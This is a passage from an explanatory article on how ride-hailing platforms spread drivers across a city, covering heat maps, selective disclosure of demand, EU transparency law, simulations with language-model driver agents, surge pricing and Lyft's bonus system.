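The simplest heat map colours each zone by its number of requests. The example city has 60 requests in zone A and 30 in zone B, so A looks twice as busy as B however the vehicles are distributed. This is true when 70 of the 100 vehicles are in A and every passenger has a car, and even when all 100 are in A. A driver who trusts this map will keep heading for A even after A has enough cars.

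A map of unmet demand colours each zone by the number of requests its vehicles cannot serve. With 50 vehicles in each zone, A has ten such requests and B has none, so the map highlights only A, until ten more vehicles arrive there. Uber's surge map, which drew drivers towards higher prices, is closer to this kind of map.

If many drivers look at a map of unmet demand at the same time, too many can still head to the same place, so the map has to count vehicles already on their way and update after each driver's decision.

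The heat maps of Haferkamp and colleagues do both. They give each possible waiting place a score:

expected cancellations − idle vehicles − driving time

Expected cancellations are the requests the fleet is likely to lose near that place over the next 90 minutes. Idle vehicles include those already driving there. Each of the three terms runs from 0 for the lowest value on the map to 1 for the highest. A place with the most expected cancellations (1), a middling number of idle vehicles (0.5) and a fairly long drive (0.4) scores 0.1. A place with fewer expected cancellations (0.6), no idle vehicles (0) and a short drive (0.2) scores 0.4, so the map shows it in a stronger green.

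Driving time depends on where the driver is, so drivers in different districts see different maps. They also check the map at different times, as each finishes a trip. Each driver reports the chosen destination to the platform, which counts that car in the next driver's map.

### A map that allows for its own effect

Expected cancellations depend on where drivers go, which in turn depends on the map. Haferkamp and colleagues deal with this circularity by simulation:

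1. They start with maps that expect no cancellations anywhere.
2. They simulate 20 working days in which drivers follow the maps, and record when and where passengers cancel.
3. They raise the expected cancellations for the places and times from which a car could have helped. The nearest place gets the most weight.
4. They draw new maps from these values and repeat the process, 20 times in all.

In one example, the best opportunities at 2:30 p.m. were in the east of the borough on the first maps, but in the north by the end.

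The test used 200 drivers in Manhattan and, separately, 200 in Brooklyn. Each fleet received about 6,400 requests between 2 and 10 pm, drawn from real Uber and Lyft trips. Passengers could share cars, and they cancelled if no car could reach them within ten minutes.

| Where idle drivers go | Cancelled in Manhattan | Cancelled in Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest waiting place | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| Wherever a central plan sends them | 2.7% | 7.0% |
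| Best place on the full heat map | 2.2% | 5.7% |

The simulation loop accounts for part of this success. It cut cancellations from about 2.6% to 2.2% in Manhattan and from 6.8% to 5.7% in Brooklyn, mostly in the first few rounds. Without the count of idle vehicles, cancellations would have been 3.0% in Manhattan and about 7.5% in Brooklyn.

The test shows that a good map can hold the information a central planner needs, but it doesn't show that real drivers would use the map as intended. Every driver in the test went to the place with the highest score, so the map worked like a set of orders. The test also compared the map with only one central planning method. That method, which the researchers adapted from another team's work, tried to cover forecast demand with as few moves as possible.

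Haferkamp and colleagues also tested a map that showed only the requests expected in the next 30 minutes. When all drivers followed it, 7.0% of passengers in Manhattan cancelled, about three times as many as with the full map. That was still better than sending every driver to the nearest waiting place, so a demand map can help a city even if it leaves busy places overcrowded.

### When drivers ignore the map

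Haferkamp and colleagues simulated lower compliance by also giving each driver a private map, based either on requests in the last ten minutes or on driving time. Drivers combined the two maps, some leaning towards recent demand or short drives and others away from them.

In Manhattan, small deviations from the demand-only map helped. Cancellations fell from 7.0% to 5.5% when drivers gave some weight to their own view of recent demand, but rose to 16.2% when they gave it a great deal. When all drivers follow a poor map, they go to the same places, and small deviations spread them out. The full map did not have this problem, so any deviation from it made results worse, and cancellations eventually reached 13.1%.

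Most drivers who deviated also made themselves worse off. Those who chased current demand spent somewhat less time on paid trips and more on empty driving. Those who avoided the busy centre, or who drove further than the map suggested, lost more paid time. The exception was drivers who preferred short moves, who had about as much paid work as the others and drove less to get it.

These drivers save effort and fuel but don't earn more, and they save only because others make the longer drives. If everyone stayed close by, the outcome would approach that of the nearest-place rule, under which 12.3% of passengers cancel. So even if a platform shows everyone an accurate map, some drivers will still have a reason not to follow it.

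### When a platform may prefer to say less

Economists call the choice of what to reveal, and to whom, information design. Candogan and Wu (2023), in *Information Design for Spatial Resource Allocation*, study a platform that knows the current demand in one location, while its drivers know only what demand is usually like there. The platform decides in advance which levels of demand it will report exactly and which it will group under one message. Drivers know this policy and move wherever they expect to earn most. Fares fall as more drivers arrive.

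An invented example shows why a vague message can raise revenue. A city centre has 100 drivers and a suburb has 20. Each driver serves one passenger, and each additional driver in a place lowers the fare there by 10 cents. Before anyone moves, the fare in both places is $20 when demand is normal. Demand in the centre is equally likely to be weak, normal or strong; weak demand lowers the initial fare there by $5, and strong demand raises it by $5. The platform takes 20% of fares and driving between the two places costs $2.40, so drivers move only if they expect the fare to be more than $3 higher in the other place.

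| Demand in the centre | Total fares if the platform reveals everything | If it reveals only weak demand | If it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $2,010 | $2,010 | $1,900 |
| Normal | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Strong | $2,850 | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Average | $2,420 | $2,437 | $2,400 |

When the platform announces strong demand, ten drivers leave the suburb for the centre. The fare in the centre drops from $25 to $24 for everyone, and total fares fall by $50. If the platform sends the same message for normal and strong demand, drivers expect a fare of $22.50 in the centre, which isn't worth the drive, so they stay in the suburb. Announcing weak demand raises total fares, because ten drivers leave the centre when it has too many.

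Candogan and Wu prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best policy reports very low and very high demand exactly and sends a single message for all levels in a range between them. That range can extend to one end of the scale, as it does here. Withholding detail helps when the surrounding markets differ greatly in size relative to the distances between them. If their sizes are similar, the platform should reveal everything. It should also do so if its commission is high, 70% or more in this example, because drivers then keep so little of any fare difference that few overreact. The main result covers uncertain demand in one place at a time.

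One objection is that the platform withholds information drivers need to earn a living. Candogan and Wu note that withholding it can raise drivers' revenue as well as the platform's. In the example, drivers gain as a group, but not every driver does. When demand is strong, withholding the information raises the earnings of a driver in the centre from $19.20 to $20 and lowers those of a driver in the suburb from $16.80 to $16.

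Passengers can also lose when the platform stays silent. If fares reflect what passengers are willing to pay, ten people in the centre go without rides they value at more than $24, while ten people in the suburb get rides they value at $21 or less, and the difference is more than the cost of the drive. The "congestion" the platform avoids is lower fares, with no cars standing idle. Information design of this kind is therefore a way to raise revenue, and it may or may not reduce crowding.

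A platform could instead tell only some drivers. *Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (2019) suggests that this may match supply and demand better than telling everyone. If 50 vehicles are in each zone of the example city and the platform tells ten drivers in B about the shortage in A, all 90 passengers get a ride. The ten drivers earn $20 each and the other 40 in B earn an average of $11.25, so someone has to decide which drivers to tell.

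### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, including decisions about pay and task prices. Platforms must also explain how much each parameter matters and how a worker's own behaviour affects the outcome. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers also gain the right to contest significant decisions and have a human review them.

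The duty covers the rules behind a decision rather than the live state of the city. A platform with a deliberately vague heat map might have to explain how it draws the map without having to show exact demand. Wang and Fielbaum cite an analysis of more than a million posts in driver forums, which found that drivers most wanted platforms to disclose their rules on pricing, promotions, routing and dispatch.

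Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed the deadline. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries with the required laws. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside those three. About half of the other countries were debating legislation. A month before the deadline, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had recently had to ask the government for a draft.

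### AI drivers who know the rules

A driver can give a plain-language explanation to an AI assistant. Wang and Fielbaum simulated what might happen next with their self-interested AI drivers. A language model acts for each driver. It receives a description of the driver's position and recent history, and of the fares, requests and idle drivers in every zone. It then chooses whether to accept a passenger, accept a paid offer to reposition, stay put, or drive elsewhere unpaid.

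In half of the set-ups, the model also receives six paragraphs explaining how the platform works, in the detail the directive requires. The market data are the same either way, so the comparison measures the effect of explaining the rules, not of showing drivers more demand data.

The platform uses one of two policies. Under the reactive policy, it offers drivers payment to go where it has just lost requests. Under the anticipatory policy, it forecasts the next half hour and makes an offer only if it expects the move to bring in more commission than it costs.

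The first experiment has ten drivers in three zones on a line: a residential district, a middle zone and a business district. Demand flows towards the business district in the morning and back in the evening. Wang and Fielbaum ran it with two AI models: Jev, which is cheap to run, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which reasons before it answers. Before the experiment, both answered all 12 questions about the rules correctly. Each cell in the table gives the result with the rules hidden, then with them disclosed. Profit is in the transport model's own units.

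| Policy and AI model | Unpaid moves per driver | Requests served | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, Jev | 9.4 → 4.9 | 41.5% → 51.8% | 17.8 → 15.1 |
| Reactive, Claude | 15.0 → 10.9 | 32.3% → 48.2% | 14.0 → 20.7 |
| Anticipatory, Jev | 6.3 → 1.2 | 43.7% → 57.8% | 9.9 → 11.7 |
| Anticipatory, Claude | 12.9 → 6.4 | 29.7% → 48.0% | 0.9 → 9.1 |

Drivers who knew the rules made fewer unpaid moves, served more passengers and earned more in all four cases. The platform's profit fell only with Jev under the reactive policy. That policy misses many good moves, so some unpaid driving makes up for them, and profit peaked at about ten unpaid moves per driver. Jev's drivers were already near ten before they knew the rules and then fell below it, while Claude's drivers came down to about ten from far above.

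The second experiment placed 500 drivers, all run by Jev, in Manhattan from 4 am to midnight on a weekday in March 2016, with about 52,000 requests sampled from taxi records. Under both policies, drivers declined about 80% of offers when they weren't told the rules and about 25% when they were. The number of unpaid moves hardly changed, at about eight per driver per day.

| Platform's daily profit | Drivers obey every instruction | AI drivers, rules hidden | AI drivers, rules disclosed |
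|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | $136,500 | $148,000 | $142,600 |
| Anticipatory policy | $136,600 | $151,000 | $151,300 |

Under the reactive policy, telling drivers the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7%. When the rules were hidden, drivers turned down most offers, but about 930 times a day a driver still made a move the platform had planned, without being paid for it. Once drivers knew the rules, they accepted the payments. The platform paid them $3,400 more a day, and its commission fell by $2,000 a day. Drivers also lost money, because their share of fares fell by about $4,600 a day, more than the extra payments, leaving each driver $2.80 a day worse off.

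The same change in behaviour did no damage under the anticipatory policy. The platform made about half as many offers, paid about half as much for each, and made them only where it expected a return. Drivers earned $4.70 more per day, the share of requests served rose by 0.3 percentage points, and profit barely changed. These differences are small enough that they could easily reverse on a different day, since the simulation covered only one weekday. The loss under the reactive policy is more convincing because it is larger and Wang and Fielbaum can trace where the money went.

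They call the anticipatory policy with AI drivers a "win-win-win" because driver income, profit and the share of requests served were all 10% to 12% higher than with obedient drivers. But obedient drivers are a weak benchmark, because they never move unless the platform pays them, and this policy seldom does. In mixed fleets, about 40% of the obedient drivers were waiting more than half an hour by the end of the evening, compared with less than 10% of the AI drivers.

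In the mixed fleets, 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers used AI. Under the reactive policy, each AI driver gained $6 to $21 a day and each obedient driver lost $3 to $7, so most of the gain came at the obedient drivers' expense. Under the anticipatory policy, AI drivers gained $71 to $90 and obedient drivers gained $2 to $10, because the AI drivers found passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride. The AI drivers' advantage shrank as more drivers used AI. When all 500 did so under the anticipatory policy, each gained $51 to $56.

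The AI drivers had no memory beyond their instructions and could not log off. The simulation therefore can't show whether disclosure would help drivers manipulate prices, for example by going offline together until a surge starts.

### Do copies of one model crowd together?

If many drivers consult the same AI model, they may all reach the same conclusion. Wang and Fielbaum test for this with the synchrony index, the measure mentioned earlier of how much drivers move in step. For example, if three out of ten drivers in a zone leave for the same destination, but independent choices would have sent two there, the index is 0.1.

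Disclosure raised the index's average for the day by about 0.03 under both policies, but only the reactive policy lost profit, so Wang and Fielbaum don't read the rise simply as harmful herding. Some of the rise also reflects busier evenings. In the hour after 8 pm, informed drivers made about 340 unpaid moves under the reactive policy, compared with 270 by uninformed drivers.

Part of the rise may still be real. All the informed drivers read that fares go up where drivers are scarce, which could send them towards the same zones. Wang and Fielbaum suggest comparing the destinations of paid and unpaid moves to find out whether this added to the waste under the reactive policy, but they have not made this comparison.

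Experiments with simpler games give more cause for concern. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the minority game, in which the smaller of two sides wins. It gives some players a stronger AI model and the rest a weaker one, and tests how long the stronger model remains an advantage as more players adopt it.

Their theory gives a simple answer. Suppose 100 players take part, and each weak player has a 60% chance of choosing side A. A strong player notices this and chooses side B 80% of the time. With 25 strong players, A gets 75 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2, or 50 players on average, and the advantage is gone. With 40 strong players, A gets only 44, so most of the strong players are now in the crowd on B and lose. In general, if a weak player favours one side with probability ½ + *ε* and a strong one chooses the other with probability *q*, the advantage disappears when the share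 of strong players reaches

2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

Above that share, strong players could still come out ahead by dividing themselves between the sides, but they lose if they all follow the same rule.

A pilot with 11 players used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for the strong players and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the weak ones. A single strong player had a small, noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weak players. Chong and colleagues then gave each strong player a private random number to help them choose differently. This made their choices less alike in most cases but did not restore the advantage, because the players seldom used the number. The pilot was tiny and tested only one pair of models. The stronger model also may not have been outguessing the weaker one at all, since a rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal.

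Other experiments support this conclusion. Chong and colleagues cite one in which 16 language models each played against a copy of itself in games that rewarded the two players for choosing differently. The copies still chose the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of humans. Using a variety of models may not solve the problem, since another study they cite found that different models' choices become more alike as the models become more capable.

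Two studies tested language models on Arthur's bar problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 AI agents could talk to one another, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that groups of language models coordinated worse than agents choosing at random with a suitable probability. Larger models overcrowded the shared resource more often, though the groups had only three or four members and differed in more than model size.

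Players in the minority game all see the same record of winning sides, but drivers differ in position and history, which makes them less likely to all choose the same place. This helps least where many similar cars wait together, as at an airport. Jev also always took the option it rated highest, so two drivers with nearly identical information would usually make the same move. Choosing at random with probabilities based on its ratings, as DiDi's large-group method does with its values, would often send them to different places.

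The AI drivers also couldn't see how many others were heading for the same destination, because the platform counted a driver who was moving unpaid in whichever zone the car was passing through. Haferkamp and colleagues' maps include those cars and change after each decision, so even identical AI models would have different information to act on. Nobody has yet tried such maps on AI drivers.

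## Can prices and bonuses spread vehicles out?

A driver who knows where all the others are will still choose the busier zone if it pays more. To change that choice, a platform or a city has to change what drivers earn in each zone. It can charge vehicles for entering a crowded zone, pay a bonus in a neglected one, or adjust fares.

### A charge, a bonus and a surge

The example city has 100 vehicles. Zone A has 60 ride requests at $20 each, and zone B has 30 at $15 each. When drivers choose for themselves, 80 go to A and 20 to B, so ten passengers in B get no ride. Serving everyone requires 60 to 70 vehicles in A and the rest in B.

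A charge for entering A achieves this if it makes the two zones equally attractive at a split within that range. With 70 vehicles in A, each earns an average of $17.14, while the 30 in B earn $15 each, so a charge of $2.14 removes the difference. With 60 in A, each earns $20, while the 40 in B compete for 30 fares and average $11.25, a difference of $8.75. Any charge from $2.14 to $8.75 therefore gets all 90 passengers a ride.

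A bonus for each trip in B must also be at least $2.14, but it can go up to $11.67. With 40 vehicles in B, only three quarters of the drivers would receive it, so a trip there would have to pay $26.67, or $11.67 more than the fare, for the drivers' average to match the $20 in A.

| Measure | Vehicles in A | Vehicles in B | Requests served | Average per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80 | $15.00 |
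| Charge of $2.14 for entering A | 70 | 30 | 90 | $15.00 |
| Bonus of $2.14 per trip in B | 70 | 30 | 90 | $17.14 |
| Charge of $0.64 in A and bonus of $1.50 in B | 70 | 30 | 90 | $16.50 |
| Fare in A raised to $24 | 96 | 4 | 64 | $15.00 |

The charge alone leaves drivers no better off, because whoever collects it receives the whole $150 gain in fares. The bonus alone costs the platform $64. When the two are combined, 70 charges of 64 cents cover the cost of 30 bonuses of $1.50, and the drivers share the gain.

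A platform that pays the bonus from its own commission may lose money. With a commission of 30%, drivers keep only 70% of the difference between the zones, so a bonus of $1.50 is enough. The 30 bonuses cost $45, which equals the platform's commission on the extra $150 in fares. With a lower commission, the bonuses would cost the platform more than the extra commission they bring in.

Raising the fare in A makes the overcrowding worse. At $24, the 60 requests there are worth $1,440, so drivers keep coming until A has 96 vehicles and their average earnings fall to the $15 they could earn in B. The city then serves 60 passengers in A and four in B. Drivers gain nothing, because the extra $240 from passengers in A only replaces the $240 they no longer earn in B.

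### When riders respond to the price

These figures assume that the number of requests stays the same, which is reasonable for a charge or bonus that riders never see. If the platform instead raised the fare in B to $17, and each extra dollar deterred one of the 30 passengers there, 88 people would want a ride instead of 90, and all 88 would get one.

The effect of the surge in A depends on total fares there, which determine how many drivers A attracts. Suppose each extra dollar puts off two of the 60 passengers. At $24, 52 requests remain, worth $1,248. They attract 83 vehicles, and the city serves 69 passengers. If each extra dollar instead puts off five passengers, 40 requests remain, worth $960. About 68 vehicles then go to A and 32 to B. Every remaining request is served, but 20 people have given up and only 70 ride.

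A surge can help in zones where drivers are reluctant to go. Suppose that 50 vehicles start in each zone, and that driving from B to A costs $12 in fuel and lost time. A driver in B earns $9 on average and would net only $8 by moving, so all of them stay and ten passengers in A get no ride. If the fare in A rises to $24 and demand holds, about 11 drivers move and all 90 passengers in the city get rides, up from 80. In the earlier example, the same surge cut service to 64 passengers. The effect depends on whether A is still short of vehicles after drivers have responded to the ordinary fares.

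### Why a platform might leave some places badly served

A price change in one district affects drivers all over the city. *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response* (Besbes, Castro and Lobel, 2021) models a platform that keeps a fixed share of fares and sets a price for every location to maximise its revenue. The number of drivers is fixed, and each driver goes where they expect to earn the most, given the price, the competition and the cost of the drive.

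They then suppose that demand jumps in one place, as it might after a concert. The best prices for the platform divide the surrounding city into rings:

- At the centre, the price rises and attracts drivers.
- Close by, conditions also improve for drivers. Some stay and others go to the centre.
- A little further out, the surge alone isn't enough to attract drivers, so the platform sets local prices that make staying unattractive.
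- Beyond that, drivers might escape by moving away from the centre. The platform makes the nearer part of this ring unattractive too. Drivers leave it for the outer part and crowd that, so it offers no better escape.
- On the outskirts, nothing changes.

A platform can earn more by worsening conditions in one place, as an invented example shows. A centre has no drivers and 20 passengers at $20 each, and a nearby district has 20 drivers and five passengers at $10 each. The platform takes 20% of each fare, and the drive to the centre costs $9. After these deductions, a driver earns $7 by going to the centre or $8 by serving a local passenger, so five drivers stay and 15 go. Fares total $350, of which the platform gets $70. If the platform sets the district's price so high that nobody there orders, all 20 drivers go to the centre, fares rise to $400 and the platform gets $80. Five drivers lose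 $1 each, and the district's five passengers lose their rides to five people in the centre.

In numerical tests, Besbes and colleagues found that such prices could earn much more than raising the price only where demand had jumped. They don't show that any platform prices this way, and a real platform might worry that passengers in the neglected rings would stop opening the app. But the model suggests that a platform may not always want to end crowding, because it may earn more by letting some places stay crowded.

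### Prices that make every trip worth accepting

In *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*, Ma, Fang and Parkes (2018) look for prices that maximise welfare, which they define as the value of trips to riders minus the costs to drivers. They begin with why drivers turn down trips. A driver just outside a surge area may refuse a request so they can drive into the area first. A driver outside a stadium may go offline until the game ends and prices rise. Others decline trips to quiet suburbs, where they might wait a long time for the next passenger.

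In one example, the Super Bowl ends in ten minutes and two drivers are at the stadium. A platform that considers only current demand sends both away with passengers who pay little. When the game ends, four fans want to leave and no car can reach them in time, so the price of even a short trip from the stadium jumps to at least $100. If one driver had refused the earlier trip and waited, that driver would have cleared $25 instead of at most $5, and total welfare would have been higher too.

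In Ma and colleagues' solution, the platform plans all trips over a short period, such as half an hour, and sets a price for every combination of origin, destination and starting time. At these prices, everyone willing to pay for a trip gets one, and no driver could earn more by following another route. A trip that takes a car away from the stadium just before the final whistle is therefore already expensive. If several sets of prices meet these requirements, the platform uses the one that pays drivers least. If a driver doesn't follow the plan, the platform calculates a new one from the cars' new positions.

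Accepting every trip is then each driver's best choice, as long as the other drivers accept theirs. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The platform and the drivers know all the supply and demand for the whole period.
- Riders want to leave at a particular moment and won't wait.
- Drivers work until the end of the period, have the same costs and don't care where they finish.

Ma and colleagues also prove that no system with the same economic properties could make acceptance a driver's best choice regardless of what other drivers do. The information assumption is the hardest to satisfy in practice, because nobody knows exactly who will order a car in the next half hour.

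These prices would end the crowding in the example city, but its drivers might not welcome them because they would make no profit. With 100 vehicles and 90 requests, ten drivers earn nothing. If a trip paid more than it cost to drive, those ten would want to be where the others are. Prices would therefore fall to drivers' costs in both zones, leaving drivers no reason to crowd into A. Welfare in this sense counts a dollar the same whether a rider or a driver has it.

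The pattern of trips also limits what prices can do. Bimpikis, Candogan and Saban, whose work Ma and colleagues summarise, show that a platform earns most when demand is balanced across locations, roughly meaning that as many people want to travel to each place as from it. Otherwise, some cars must return empty, and someone has to pay for those drives. In their simulations, pricing trips by origin earned more than charging one price everywhere, but pricing by destination as well added little. Ma and colleagues' prices depend on both. The two approaches may differ because Bimpikis and colleagues assume steady demand and an unlimited supply of drivers at a fixed cost, whereas the stadium example involves a sudden rush and too few cars.

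### Who gained from surge pricing in Houston

Theory doesn't settle how much surge prices help in practice. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates this with a model based on Uber's data. The paper compares surge pricing with uniform pricing, under which Uber sets the general price level and fares otherwise depend only on a trip's distance and duration.

| | Effect of surge pricing, as a share of gross revenue |
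|---|---|
| Riders | +3.57% |
| Drivers | −0.98% |
| Uber's current profits | −0.50% |
| Total welfare | +2.15% |

The data come from central Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. Castillo (2020), an earlier working paper with the same title, describes about half a million trips. Prices changed every two minutes and differed between hexagons about 400 metres across. The working paper estimated the total gain at 3.53% of revenue, or 41 cents per trip. At the same revenue per trip, the newer estimate is about 25 cents.

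According to the working paper, riders gain from surge pricing while drivers lose, for three reasons. When cars are scarce, surge pricing gives them to the riders who value them most, but drivers don't benefit from carrying those riders rather than others. It also saves time for both sides, and riders value their time much more highly than drivers do. Finally, it lets Uber charge less on average. Under uniform pricing, Uber would have to keep fares high all the time, because otherwise it would run out of nearby cars at busy moments and drivers would face the long pick-ups of a wild goose chase.

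Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women, while riders at all income levels gain. Surge pricing also reduces Uber's current profits. The model assumes that Uber accepts this loss because it also considers the benefits to riders and drivers, for the sake of its long-term profits.

These estimates cover all the effects of surge pricing, including some riders deciding not to travel, so they don't isolate the benefit of moving drivers to better places. They also can't show what would happen where drivers and riders can switch between several apps.

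### From a percentage to a fixed amount

A surge price is an uncertain reward for a driver who has to travel to reach it. Traditionally, Uber multiplied fares during a surge, so a surge of 1.6 added $4.80 to an $8 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. A driver who reached the surge area and got the short trip might finish it to find that the surge had ended.

*Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) shows that multiplying fares during a surge gives drivers a reason to refuse short trips during the surge and long trips outside it. A short trip uses up surge time for little extra money, while a long trip at normal fares may make the driver miss the next surge. Adding the same amount to every surge fare makes short trips pay more per minute, which compensates drivers for the surge time they use up. This work informed Uber's switch to surges of this kind, with an adjustment for very long trips.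 In data from RideAustin, a ride-hailing service in Texas, fixed amounts also matched the value of drivers' time better than multipliers did.

Their model doesn't include locations, so it explains which trips drivers accept but not where they go. But with a fixed amount, a driver can also see more clearly what a move to another zone is worth.

*Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) describes problems with Lyft's old surge map. Prices at three spots within a mile of one another rose and fell quickly and unpredictably. Even a driver who arrived before the price fell might be sent to a passenger just outside the surge area, where the fare was lower. The map also didn't show how many drivers each area needed. An area with 10 cars for 20 requests and one with 100 cars for 200 requests could show similar prices,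 although the first needed 10 more cars and the second needed 100.

Under the replacement, Personal Power Zones, Lyft shows a driver an area and a fixed bonus. The driver qualifies by entering the area and receives the money after completing the next ride. In the American survey, drivers responded more strongly to a similar guaranteed bonus than to a surge.

### Setting the bonuses

Lyft's first version of its bonus system repeated the mistake of single-vehicle guidance by basing bonuses on the estimated value of one more driver in each place. The estimate was accurate for one driver but not for many, because the value of extra drivers falls steeply once a place has as many drivers as requests. In the example city with 50 vehicles in each zone, an extra vehicle in A brings in $20 until ten have arrived, and nothing after that. If the platform offers all 50 drivers in B a bonus based on the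 first one's value, it pays for 40 useless moves. Lyft sometimes spent as much as 15 times its budget and had to withdraw the product from a major city.

The later version repeats this process throughout the day:

1. Lyft keeps a virtual account for each location. When a rider there requests a trip at a surge price, the extra amount goes into the account. Lyft corrects the balance later if the rider cancels or the fare changes.
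2. An optimisation program chooses how many drivers to invite from each location to each other one. It takes account of how likely they are to accept, and keeps some cars in reserve so that pick-ups stay short.
3. A second calculation sets the bonuses so that the expected payments fit the accounts near each destination. Drivers invited to the same place get the same offer.

Suppose the accounts near a station hold $60, and Lyft invites 20 drivers who each have a 50% chance of accepting. It expects ten to come, so it can offer each driver $6.

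This method counts expected arrivals, so it doesn't treat each driver as the only one. It also requires drivers to know only the bonus, whereas theories of spatial pricing, including Ma and colleagues' model, commonly assume that drivers know exactly what they would earn elsewhere.

### What Lyft's bonuses achieved

Lyft tested the new system against the old map in selected cities, then introduced it in all 320 cities where it operated. In the tests, bookings rose by slightly more than 0.5%, pick-up times fell by 1.1%, and drivers cancelled 12.5% fewer trips. Drivers' total earnings stayed the same, though the median driver earned 20 cents more per hour. Less experienced drivers benefited most.

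A gain of 0.5% is more believable than many larger figures, because the usual comparison can be badly misleading. Ong and colleagues tested a similar incentive by switching it off completely on some days and offering it to half the users on others. Bookings appeared to rise by 39.7% when they compared users with and without the incentive, but by only 1.6% when they compared whole days.

The large figure was wrong because drivers with the incentive took passengers from drivers without it. The same effect may have inflated the income gains in DiDi's trials.

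Because Lyft couldn't switch its new app design on and off every day, it gave the new system to half the drivers and used a model to estimate what would have happened if every driver or no driver had had it. In the test of the similar incentive, this method gave 1.2%, close to the 1.6% from comparing whole days. But the gap of 0.4 percentage points is almost as large as the 0.5% gain the method was later used to measure, so the direction of Lyft's result is more certain than its exact size.

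### Why the largest shortage may not deserve the largest bonus

Xu and colleagues, who include Lyft's Hao Yi Ong, show that a platform can lose money by offering the highest bonus where the most passengers are waiting. The platform pays the bonus to every driver who gets a passenger in the zone, including those who would have got one anyway.

Suppose zone C has 30 requests and 20 drivers, and zone D has seven requests and five drivers. In each zone, a $1 bonus attracts two more drivers, and each additional trip is worth $8 to the platform. The platform gains $16 in either zone, but because every driver in the zone receives the bonus, it pays $22 in C and $7 in D. The bonus is worthwhile only in D, even though C is short ten drivers and D is short two.

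The gain also depends on where the drivers come from. If they would have served equally valuable passengers where they were, the platform has paid to move the shortage. Sadeghi notes in *On Re-Balancing Self-Interested Agents in Ride-Sourcing Transportation Networks* that surge pricing can lengthen waits in low-demand areas by drawing drivers away.

Xu and colleagues' method finds the bonuses by repeated adjustment. It starts with a map of bonuses and predicts how many drivers will move to a nearby zone, stop work or come online. It then calculates the most profitable matching of those drivers with passengers, which also gives the value of one more driver in each zone. The method raises a bonus where the drivers it would attract or retain are worth more than the additional payments, and lowers it where they are worth less. It doesn't allow neighbouring zones to have very different bonuses.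 To avoid Lyft's original mistake, the method recalculates the drivers' value after each adjustment and checks similar bonus maps, because that value can change abruptly.

The researchers tested the method on New York taxi data from nine two-minute periods in January 2015. Each period had 521 to 680 requests and about half as many available drivers. The method earned 2.38% to 8.43% more profit than the best rival method, and about 28% to 37% more than offering no bonuses.

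In New York, the best alternative to the full method was a simple bonus rule that combined each zone's shortage with the value of trips and drivers' responsiveness. It captured most of the gain from bonuses there, so the full method was only modestly better. In an invented city of 150 zones with half as many drivers as requests, the same rule earned 16% less than offering no bonuses, while the full method earned 31% more. Shortages can therefore be useful for setting bonuses, but a rule based on them may do harm if it doesn't account for how the platform will match the drivers afterwards.

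All these gains are simulated. The taxi records supplied the locations and the requests, but the researchers chose how strongly drivers would respond and assumed that a pool of offline drivers was ready to start. In the invented city, errors of up to 50% in the assumed responses reduced profit by an average of only 3.25% or less. The tests also cover a single decision at a time, so they don't show where the cars would be half an hour later. And because the method maximises the platform's profit, a higher profit doesn't necessarily mean drivers earn more.

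### Paying for moves that drivers would make anyway

In the example city, the $2.14 bonus per trip in B goes to 30 drivers, 20 of whom would have been there without it. About $43 of the $64 paid therefore seems wasted.

But paying only the ten who move from A wouldn't work for long. Once they had left, the remaining drivers in A would average $17.14, so the unpaid drivers in B, on $15, would start to leave for A. Some of the money that seems wasted therefore pays to keep drivers where they are. Xu and colleagues include this benefit in their calculation by counting drivers who would otherwise stop work or move away.

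A platform wastes money when it pays a driver who would have made the same move, or stayed, without the payment. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, for example, AI drivers who learned the platform's rules began to accept payment for moves that many had previously made unpaid.

Sadeghi calculates the smallest payment that will persuade a particular driver to go where the platform prefers. It is the difference between what the driver expects to earn, after driving costs, in their own preferred place and in the platform's. If a driver expects $117 for the rest of the day by waiting at the station and $111 by waiting at the hospital, just over $6 is enough to send them to the hospital. A driver who already prefers the hospital needs no payment.

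To pay so precisely, a platform would have to know what each driver expects, which Sadeghi assumes it can learn from data on drivers' behaviour. The driver refuses if the platform guesses too low, and the platform wastes money if it guesses too high. Individual offers also mean that two drivers may receive different amounts for the same move, whereas Lyft deliberately offers the same bonus to everyone going to the same place.

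### Going offline to raise the price

Drivers can also create the shortage that surge pricing is meant to relieve. Several times a night at Reagan National Airport in Washington, groups of Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then switched them back on when the price had risen.

In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) explain the temptation to go offline with a game between two drivers. Suppose there are 1.5 passengers on average, the normal fare is $10, and a surge fee rises to as much as $10 as drivers go offline. A driver who goes offline returns in time to catch the higher fare, but the other driver gets the first passenger if they stayed online. The table shows what one driver can expect to earn.

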